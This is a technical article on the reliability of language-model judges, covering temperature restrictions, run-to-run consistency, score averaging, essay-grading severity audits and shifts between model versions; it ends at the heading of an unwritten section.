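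Greater precision makes rounding errors much smaller, so fewer near-ties flip, including when someone else repeats the work on different hardware. It doesn't guarantee identical output, however. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical output on a fixed setup, but a different type of GPU or a new software version may still change the order of the additions. A researcher who wants others to reproduce a judge's verdicts exactly should therefore publish the hardware and software versions along with the model and prompt.

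### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Tamba's first remedy, setting the temperature to zero, is already unavailable on many new models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, top_k and a related sampling setting, top_p, as removed from the API version dated October 21, 2026. On earlier versions, the restriction applies only to newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Without top_k, users also can't force greedy decoding as Tamba did.

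OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer that level, so it rejects the temperature setting.

| Models | Can the user set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
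| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | No |
| Older Claude models still available | Only through API versions before October 21, 2026 |

OpenAI's guide applies the same rule to log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. Their loss may matter more to evaluators. When a judge outputs only a verdict, log probabilities can show in a single call that it had a 60% chance of choosing A and a 40% chance of choosing B. Estimating that split from repeated verdicts with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 96 runs.

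Google has taken a milder approach. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that Google's guide to Gemini 3 recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may make the model worse at complex tasks. The researchers had run their physics test at 0.7, so they repeated it at 1.0 with 30 attempts per question. On one question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 57% at 0.7 to 23% at 1.0. The test had many questions, so a large change on one of them is weak evidence about temperature in general, but it shows why evaluators should check such advice on their own task.

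Restrictions like these can introduce an unnoticed inconsistency into a study. If software requests temperature zero, gets an error and retries without the setting, the job will finish, but the judges will have run at different temperatures. The software used in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long documents, retried in this way, but it made the inconsistency visible by recording the temperature actually used for each call. The records show that all 2,366 calls to Claude Opus 4.7 ran at the default temperature, while all 3,600 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero.

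Researchers can also be wrong about which models have the restriction. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, used default temperatures for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because, it said, their APIs did not support zero. Yet Ayyagari ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at zero through Google's cloud platform. The limit may have come from the particular service or from having reasoning turned on. *AgentJudgeBench* argues that the difference hardly matters, because agreement with the reference labels moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. That is good evidence about average agreement but little evidence about repeatability, since flips toward and away from the correct label can cancel out.

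Some evidence suggests that judges that can't run at temperature zero are less consistent. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature zero, gave 15 of the students the same total score every time. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, did so for only 3 students, and one student's score varied by 5 points. The researchers advise against grading with models that can't run at low temperatures unless the grading also includes stability checks and human review.

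The advice to add checks is sensible, but the experiment can't show that temperature caused the difference. GPT-5 is a different model and reasons before it answers, so small differences are more likely to grow. Running GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 would have helped separate the explanations. GPT-4.1 also changed the total for 8 of the 23 students, so it would have needed the same checks.

### What an evaluator can still fix or record

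The choice of model still matters most, and evaluators should record its exact identifier. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier even though it has no date. OpenAI's model page for GPT-6 Astra likewise lists a default version with no date in its name. Recording the dates of the calls also makes later changes easier to trace.

An exact model identifier doesn't help once the model has been retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in *The Instability of Safety*, in February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Ayyagari's judges, on November 30. Other platforms may keep a model longer, and Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models. Still, anyone who relies on a hosted judge should save every verdict along with the full text that produced it.

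Switching judges partway through a study can bias the results in a subtler way. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero to grade 16 models and Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't accept that setting, to grade four others. When the researchers had other judges regrade 100 items, they found 89% to 94% agreement and concluded that the judge's version had not affected the results. But the remaining disagreements could still matter if they mostly favored the same side. For example, if Opus 4.8 were slightly more lenient, the four models it graded would gain an advantage. Having both versions grade the same answers would test this directly.

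Evaluators now need to be as careful with reasoning effort as they used to be with temperature. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and leaving it unset can cause the same kind of trouble as in aisev. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits effort runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5 but ran at "high" on Opus 5, so an evaluator who changed only the model's name would also change the effort. Even at the same effort level, the two models aren't fully comparable, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5.

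The record should also include the prompt and the required output format. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, the software could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. Ayyagari then switched to formats that the API enforces. For Claude, this meant forcing the model to submit its verdict through a tool. Opus 5.5 no longer allows forced tool use, so repeating the study with that judge would require another method, such as Anthropic's structured outputs. If evaluators drop unreadable verdicts without reporting them, readers can mistake the effect of a format change for a change in the judge.

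*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is a good example of what to report when a model rejects temperature settings. For Claude Opus 5, it reports the model identifier, the reasoning effort (high), the output limit (24,000 tokens) and the dates of the calls. It also counts refusals and technical errors separately from unreadable answers. The output limit includes the reasoning, so a judge that reasons for too long may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict.

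Evaluators can still choose the number of runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five per judge, along with a 95% interval for the flip rate. Five runs can give a useful average over hundreds of items, but they are a poor test of any single item. If an item's flip rate is 10%, all five runs will agree 59% of the time. When one verdict could block or approve a system's release, it makes sense to use five runs to find the unstable items, run those many more times, and send the ones with the most evenly split verdicts to human reviewers.

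For exact repeatability, the best option is an open-weight judge on hardware that the evaluator controls. The evaluator also needs batch-invariant kernels and an unchanged hardware and software setup. In *The Instability of Safety*, Qwen 2.5 7B ran at temperature zero on vLLM, a program for serving open models, and produced five identical responses for only 17.6% of prompts. Once the setup is repeatable, the judge gives the same verdict on every rerun, even for a near-tie, so rerunning it can't identify close calls. If the judge outputs only a verdict, the logits can show whether the call was close. If it reasons first, the evaluator can turn sampling back on and count how often the verdict changes.

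## Six temperatures tested against human preferences

Evaluators also need to know whether the most repeatable temperature gives the best agreement with people. Li and colleagues tested judges at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Their main judges were Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, open-weight models that still accept any temperature.

Each judge assessed 500 pairs of answers, of which 350 came from MT-Bench and had human labels. The other 150 pairs were answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. These had no human labels, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct answers and used its verdicts instead. Agreement on MMLU-Pro therefore measures how well a judge matches a stronger model rather than people.

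The judges worked in three formats. They picked the better answer, picked it with the help of a reference answer, or scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, with the higher score winning. Each format had a direct prompt, which asked only for the verdict or score, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked for a brief explanation first. With ten random seeds at each temperature, this came to 180,000 calls per judge.

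### Agreement, consistency and unreadable answers

These are the results for pairwise judging on MT-Bench:

| Judge and prompt | T | Agreement with humans | Consistency | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, direct | 0.01 | 61% | 98% | 0% |
| | 1 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| | 3 | 59% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Next, chain of thought | 0.01 | 59% | 94% | 4% |
| | 1 | 59% | 90% | 6% |
| | 3 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
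| Gemma 3, direct | 0.01 | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| | 1 | 59% | 99% | 0% |
| | 3 | 58% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, chain of thought | 0.01 | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| | 1 | 56% | 96% | 0% |
| | 3 | 55% | 86% | 7% |

Consistency is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict on an item. Ties count as a separate verdict in the agreement figures, so these are comparable with the 66% that GPT-4 reached in the original MT-Bench study, not with its better-known 85%.

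The lowest temperature gave the most consistent verdicts, but its agreement with human preferences was barely higher than at T = 1. Across all 12 combinations of judge, format and prompt on MT-Bench, moving from 0.01 to 1 raised agreement by a point in one case, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it by one or two points in four. On average, agreement fell by 0.3 points. At T = 3, agreement was lower in all 12 cases, by 3.3 points on average and 13 in the worst case. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly found that agreement with people hardly changed when Llama and Gemini judges ran at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.

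Li and colleagues' judges probably gave more consistent verdicts at T = 1 than they would have with unrestricted sampling, because the researchers set top_p to 0.95. This setting limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach 95%, so a verdict with a probability above 95% became certain.

High temperatures also produced many answers that the software couldn't read. The judges had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and a high temperature raises the combined probability of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Suppose 50,000 wrong tokens each have a logit 30 below the right token's. At T = 1, the chance of picking one of them is about 5 in a billion. At T = 3, the gap shrinks to 10 and the chance rises to 69%, although top_p would reduce it somewhat.

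A low temperature doesn't guarantee readable output either. With chain of thought, 25% of Qwen3-Next's pairwise answers on MMLU-Pro were unreadable even at T = 0.01, compared with none under the direct prompt. Mathematical notation may be partly responsible, because a stray quotation mark or backslash in the explanation is enough to break JSON.

The published formula for agreement counts unreadable answers as disagreements, but the researchers appear to have left them out. If they had counted them, Qwen3-Next with chain of thought would have matched humans on 84% of its readable answers at T = 3, up from 61% at T = 0.01, which is hard to believe. If they did leave them out, the table's 53% at T = 3 covers only readable answers, and the model matched the human verdict on only about a third of all items.

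### What the "±" measures

For Qwen3-Next's direct pairwise verdicts, Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.61 ± 0.00 at T = 0.01 and 0.62 ± 0.01 at T = 1. The "±" appears to be the standard deviation across ten runs on the same 350 items. It reflects how much agreement would change if the researchers reran the judge, but not how much it would change with different items. It is therefore not a full margin of error, and these figures don't establish that the higher temperature is better.

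Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of error:

total variance = variance between items + variance between runs

In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and the first gets 50 right while the second gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the two-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better, because each score would typically move by about five points on a new set of questions.

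For 61% agreement on 350 items, the standard error from the choice of items is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 350) = 0.026, or 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 66%. This interval is probably too narrow because many of the items share a question. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe MT-Bench as having 80 questions with about 30 pairs of answers each, so a sample of 350 pairs has four or five per question on average. If results on the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 3.0 points.

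Comparing two independent samples of 350 items would give a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference. Li and colleagues used the same items at every temperature, which allows a more precise paired comparison. Only items whose result changes between two temperatures affect the difference.

Suppose we compare one run at each temperature and Qwen3-Next's agreement with the human label changes on 14 of the 350 items, which would be roughly in line with its consistency. If it gains agreement on nine items and loses it on five, the net gain is four items, or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error is about √14 / 350 = 0.011, also 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +3 points. A fair coin tossed 14 times would give a split at least this uneven 42% of the time.

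Averaging ten runs at each temperature makes the comparison more precise still. In this example, the result changed on 4% of items, and the reported consistencies suggest that run-to-run noise explains about three of those four percentage points. Ten runs reduce that part to a tenth:

√((0.01 + 0.03 / 10) / 350) = 0.006

A one-point gain would then have an interval from about −0.2 to 2.2 points, which still includes zero. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the unrounded difference between 0.61 and 0.62 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. This was also the only one of the 12 combinations where agreement rose, and one small gain among that many could easily occur by chance. With single runs and the same rate of change, estimating the difference to within one point would take about 1,500 items.

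Repeated runs help much less when the aim is to estimate agreement at one temperature. Ten runs instead of one would reduce Qwen3-Next's standard error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of items. But Wang found that in paired comparisons of models, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, the smallest difference that a typical unpaired comparison can detect is 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

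The "±" can also reveal problems with the runs. At T = 3, Qwen3-Next's rate of unreadable answers under the direct pairwise prompt was 7% ± 7 points. If each answer had failed independently, the rate would have varied by only about 1.4 points between runs, so the failures must have clustered in certain runs. One possible reason is that all items in a run shared a random seed, so the same unlucky draw spoiled many answers at once. Giving each item its own seed would avoid this.

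### Does temperature leave the order of verdicts unchanged?

Temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so Li and colleagues infer that it should mainly affect how much verdicts vary and have little effect on average accuracy.

This doesn't follow, even for a verdict of a single token. Suppose that on a group of close items with two possible verdicts, the judge's most probable verdict is right with probability a, and sampling departs from it with probability f. Greedy decoding gives an accuracy of a. If f is the same for all of these items, sampling gives

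a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1)

Sampling therefore lowers accuracy when the judge is right more than half the time and raises it when the judge is usually wrong. With a = 60% and f = 40%, accuracy on the close items falls by 8 points. If close items make up a tenth of the test, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points.

This helps explain why agreement changed so little. A consistency of 96% means that between 2% and 4% of verdicts differ from the judge's most common one. Even if every differing verdict reduced agreement, Qwen3-Next's agreement could have fallen by no more than about 4 points at T = 1 under the direct pairwise prompt.

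The argument about order can fail when the judge scores each answer separately, even if each score is a single token. Consider two answers on a 1-to-5 scale:

| | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Answer Y | 45% | 55% | 0% |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, so the verdict is always a tie. With sampling at T = 1, both get a 4 only 30% of the time, and X wins the other 70%. The most probable score for each answer is still 4, but the most common verdict changes from a tie to a win for X.

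It can also fail when the judge writes an explanation first, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Greedy decoding follows the most probable first step, which may not lead to the most probable verdict. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of opening with accuracy, after which it chooses A 95% of the time. It has a 30% chance of opening with clarity and a 30% chance of opening with completeness, and after either one it chooses B 95% of the time. Greedy decoding always opens with accuracy and picks A, but at T = 1 the judge picks B 59% of the time.

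Such reversals seem to have been rare or to have canceled out, since average agreement on MT-Bench under chain-of-thought prompts was nearly the same at T = 0.01 and T = 1.

### The split at 1.5

Li and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of temperature by comparing all runs at 1.5 or above with all runs below 1.5. With chain of thought, the higher-temperature runs agreed with the labels 2.9 points less often, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.9. With direct prompts, agreement fell by 0.6 points, and the interval included zero. The share of unreadable answers rose by 8.6 points with chain of thought and 1.3 points without it.

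This is useful evidence against very high temperatures, but evaluators usually choose between 0 and 1, which are both in the cooler group, and the group average doesn't show which is better. For example, the average would be 61% if agreement at the three lowest temperatures were 62%, 61% and 60%, or if the order were reversed.

The researchers ran the same items, prompts and judges at every temperature, so simple averages already give a fair comparison. Their statistical method, which corrects for other differences between the groups, therefore adds little.

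They also report correlations of −0.82 to −0.93 between temperature and agreement. These don't show that temperature has a large effect, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If agreement fell by exactly a tenth of a point for each unit of temperature, the correlation would be −1.

Li and colleagues also claim that high temperatures make judges more thorough. Their evidence is a handful of sample responses, some of which suggest the opposite. One question asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, which is 35/36. Assistant A answered 1/3 and Assistant B answered 1. At T = 3, the judge wrongly wrote that B had reached the correct result and called B preferable, but its final verdict was a tie. Because the tie contradicts the judge's own explanation, it looks more like a loss of coherence than the more comprehensive reasoning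 Li and colleagues take it to show.

### Averaging the judge's scores

The stronger case for sampling is that several samples together contain information that one greedy score discards. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this case in *G-EVAL*. They asked GPT models to rate news summaries from 1 to 5 and noticed that one score, such as 3, often dominated, so many summaries tied even when some were slightly better than others.

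Their remedy was to weight each possible score s by its probability p(s) and add up the results:

score = Σ p(s) × s

GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so these were estimated by sampling 20 scores at T = 1. GPT-3.5's probabilities could be used directly.

In the earlier example, X and Y both have a top score of 4. Their means are 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45 for X and 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 3 = 3.55 for Y. The mean preserves the judge's clear preference for X, and lowering the temperature gradually erases it:

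| T | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 3.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 4.12 | 3.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Using the weighted score raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Tau compares the number of pairs the judge orders correctly with the number it orders wrongly. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to how tau treats ties. Suppose a judge orders 60 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly, and ties another 20. Leaving out the ties gives (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.50. If the judge then breaks the ties better than chance, getting 12 right and 8 wrong, tau still falls to (72 − 28) / 100 = 0.44.

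Later experiments found clearer gains. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared one greedy score with three ways of combining five sampled scores. The figures are correlations with human scores on a 1-to-5 scale:

| Judge | Greedy | Majority | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

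The mean did best for both judges. Yamauchi and colleagues explain that it can give a score such as 4.5 when the judge's scores vary between 4 and 5, while a majority vote or a median of five must be a whole number. Using the mean instead of the majority accounted for well over half of the gain for GPT-4o, but majority voting alone provided about two thirds of the gain for Llama.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, calculated the mean score from token probabilities, without repeated sampling. Across four judges, several formats and two benchmarks, the mean was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. The gains were large when judges scored answers separately without giving an explanation. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses with one labelled better, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for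 GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Ties explain nearly all of the gain from using the mean. GPT-4o's top scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie received half credit. On those pairs, the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. Breaking the ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. When GPT-4o chose directly between two responses, there were fewer ties to break, and the mean added less than a point.

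Asking for an explanation first also made the mean less useful. Wang and colleagues found that chain of thought narrowed the distribution of scores, because each score depended on the reasoning the judge had already written. They generated that reasoning greedily, so their probabilities don't reflect how the score might change with different reasoning. Measuring that requires sampling the whole response several times.

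An average can stay informative even when single scores are very noisy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1, but the Spearman correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88. This was a fairly easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels, which the researchers had set themselves instead of asking people to rate the responses.

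Even a mean discards some information. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both have a mean of 4. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined the full distributions of six small judges before calculating a score. In the paper's original ten tests, this method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.383, against 0.304 when the judges were given equal weight. The advantage over the best single judge in each test was smaller, at 0.042, and its interval included zero.

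### When extra samples are worth the cost

Taking 20 samples costs more than taking one because the judge generates about 20 times as much output and, without caching, processes the prompt 20 times. Using token probabilities avoids this extra cost where the provider still supplies them.

Dropping the explanation can offset much of the expense of sampling five times. With a detailed rubric and a reference answer in the prompt, the mean of five GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.664 without explanations and 0.666 with them. Five scores without explanations may cost less than one score with a long explanation, especially when the material being judged is short.

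Evaluators should probably improve the prompt before they take more samples. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed both the rubric and the reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.666 to 0.487. That loss is nearly six times as large as the gain from replacing a greedy score with a five-sample mean.

Extra samples are most useful when human labels are scarce and the evaluator wants to compare two judges or prompts on the same items, because additional runs provide more information from the existing labels. They also help when many scores tie. But the judge has to be validated the same way it will be used. The 0.666 applies to the mean of five samples, so it doesn't validate a judge that is run once per item.

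## Essay judges that repeat their scores and still misgrade

Averaging a judge's repeated scores estimates its usual score more precisely, but that score may be far from the one a person would give. This matters in essay grading, where a score can decide whether a student passes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli tested LLM judges for the kinds of error that researchers have long studied in human examiners.

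The audit used 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each had one human score from a website that corrects practice essays. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay independently. The English essays came from four sets, each with its own question.

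Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, without writing explanations. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider cut off access partway through the study.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, which means fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data so that the results can't influence them. The main predictions fared as follows:

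| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges differ substantially in severity | Supported |
| Judges give repeatable scores with few runs | Supported |
| Judges are as accurate as a second trained rater | Not supported |
| Correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with humans | Not supported |
| New versions change severity but not agreement with humans | Refuted, because agreement usually changed too |
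| Judges let an overall impression affect separate sub-scores more than trained raters do | Unresolved |

The protocol became public only after data collection, so outsiders can't confirm when Sunkavalli finalized it. But the number of failed predictions suggests that the hypotheses weren't tailored to the results.

### Repeat scores at two temperatures

On the ENEM essays, run-to-run changes made up only 8% of the total variance in scores. This was a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of 43 points. Differences in severity between judges made up 17% of the total, and most of the rest came from differences between the essays.

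Sunkavalli measured repeatability with a coefficient called dependability:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + run-to-run variance / k)

where k is the number of runs averaged. With the audit's average figures, one run gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88, and three runs give 0.96. Nine judges reached 0.80, the audit's target, with one run, and the other three needed two. The formula has no term for severity, so a judge that scored every essay 189 points too low could still have a φ of 1.

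Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score 125 of the essays at temperature zero. This removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. One judge gave identical scores every time. A 38% cut in variance would lower a standard deviation of 43 points only to 34.

A student's expected score depended far more on the choice of judge than on the temperature. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points between the two temperatures. The most lenient of the 12 judges, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points.

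### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose people give an essay 600 points, and a judge with a severity of 100 points gives it 540, 490 and 470 in three runs. Without random error, the judge would have given it 500 every time, so the random errors are +40, −10 and −30. Averaging the three runs cancels these errors, but the resulting score of 500 is still 100 points too low.

In general, a judge's average squared error has three parts:

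error² = severity² + disagreement² + run-to-run variance / k

Disagreement here means a consistent difference between the judge's scores and the human scores on particular essays, after accounting for how harsh or lenient the judge is overall. It includes differences caused by mistakes in the human scores. Averaging more runs reduces only the random variation between runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error on ENEM was 243 points, even after averaging three runs. If its run-to-run variance was near the average for all judges, averaging unlimited runs would have reduced the error only to about 242. Correcting its severity, which lowered its scores by 189 points on average, would have reduced the error to √(243² − 189²), or about 153.

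Earlier experiments found that averaging a judge's scores can still break ties and improve its ranking of responses, but it often does little for accuracy. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) found that majority votes of up to seven runs did not significantly improve accuracy when judges graded 900 students' explanations of their mathematics.

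### The error between two trained raters

Human raters also disagree about essays, so the audit compared the judges' errors with the typical difference between the two trained ASAP raters. Both figures are root mean squared errors, meaning the square root of the average squared difference.

| ASAP essay set | Between the two raters | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
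| 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 2.74 | 2.63 |

Much of the judges' failure comes from scoring too harshly. On set 7, even the least severe judge scored essays too low by an average of 24% of the scale. The scale spans 12 points, so severity alone produces an average error of 2.9 points, well above the raters' 1.88. The two raters' averages differed by only about 1% of the scale.

Severity can't explain all of the error, though. The best judge's error on set 1 was 0.85, and only Nova 2 Lite was lenient enough to have achieved it. Without its severity of about 0.47 points, its error would still have been √(0.85² − 0.47²) = 0.71, above the raters' 0.63.

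The one success came from Qwen3-32B on set 8, which contains long narrative essays. Its severity there was only 1% of the scale, and the two raters agreed less about the order of the essays than on any other set. Its lead of 0.11 points is weak evidence that it was better than a trained rater. With 350 essays, each error has a standard error of about 0.10, and Qwen was the best of 11 judges, so the lead may be partly luck.

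The comparison may also favor the judges. If Sunkavalli measured the judges' errors against the average of the two raters' scores, as with severity, the judges were compared with a less noisy target than each rater was, since the raters were compared only with each other. Assuming equally good raters with independent errors, a third rater's expected error against that average would be 2.74 × √(1.5/2) = 2.37, lower than Qwen's.

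### A perfect rank correlation with every score too low

Because Spearman's ρ ignores severity, even a perfect ρ can accompany many wrong pass/fail decisions. Suppose a judge scores every essay exactly two points too low on a scale from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 6:

| Essay | Human score | Judge score | Human result | Judge result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Pass | Fail |
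| 3 | 7 | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | Pass | Pass |

The order is identical, so ρ = 1, yet the judge fails half of the students who should pass. Cohen's κ for the pass/fail decisions is only 0.29. (If some essays had human scores of 0 and 1, the judge would have to give them both 0, and the tie would lower ρ slightly.)

The audit's judges show the same problem on real essays. Their Pearson correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Pearson correlation also ignores constant offsets. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly equal correlations, at 0.50 and 0.53, even though their average scores differed by 219 points.

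With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite passing scores from the human reference. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the judge's average offset and subtracted it from the other scores. This cut wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the results were still wrong, because a constant correction can't fix disagreements about particular essays.

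Severity also matters when users read a score as an absolute measure of quality or compare scores from different judges. For example, if the judge in the table scored only essay 5 and a person scored the rest, essays 4 and 5 would tie at 8. Severity doesn't matter for picking the best five essays out of 100 if one judge scores them all with the same severity.

A judge can also match the human average and still rank essays poorly. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, gave judges graded examples before they marked physics essays. This brought the judges' average mark close to the human average, but their rankings still barely correlated with the human rankings. A validation report should therefore include the average signed difference from human scores as well as ρ. If there is a pass mark, it should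 also include agreement on who passes, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, does.

Some judges' severity also varies with essay quality. On ENEM, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the marker scored too high by chance, and a second marker would tend to score them lower. To check for this on ASAP, Sunkavalli sorted essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on set 8. On some tests, then, subtracting the same number from every score would help some students and hurt others.

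A judge's severity on one task may not carry over to another task or to reworded instructions. Most judges in the audit were harsher than people, but *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate-speech ratings, found that every language model tested was less severe than the median human rater. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions, the judges' severity ranking stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

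### New versions with new standards

The audit included five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. Severity changed by more than chance would explain in all five:

| Change of judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

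A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. Keeping the temperature fixed wouldn't have prevented the drop. The smallest of these changes is about twice the largest effect of temperature on any judge's average.

Rescoring the same essays with both versions can reveal such a change. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 47 points, the standard error of their average is 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100.

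Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found even larger changes in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and rated them from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 favoring acceptance. In a sample of 22 papers, switching to the newer version changed 15 verdicts from acceptance to rejection and none from rejection to acceptance. Rerunning either version changed the verdict on only one paper.

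On another 57 papers, Opus 4.6 favored accepting 58% and Opus 5.5 favored 14%, while 30% of human reviews favored acceptance. The two versions still ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions. Setting a separate cutoff for each version, so that each accepted its own top 30%, raised their agreement from 32 of 56 papers under the original ratings to about 46.

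Both studies used hosted models, so changes in the companies' serving software could have contributed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out hidden updates by using fixed copies of open-weight models at a temperature of 0.6. Their judges scored research proposals, and the three changes of version had quite different effects:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
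- Gemma 4's average on the main set of proposals was close to Gemma 3's, but 39% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Rerunning the same version would have explained only about a tenth of that turnover.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one.

Correcting the average score would help with Qwen, but it can't restore Gemma's old ranking or recover differences between essays that no longer appear in Mistral's scores. Mistral also shows that repeatability can be misleading, because a judge that gives nearly every essay the same score will usually give that score again.

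A newer version of a judge model isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement in pairwise judging between successive MiniMax models.

### Evidence from other judges

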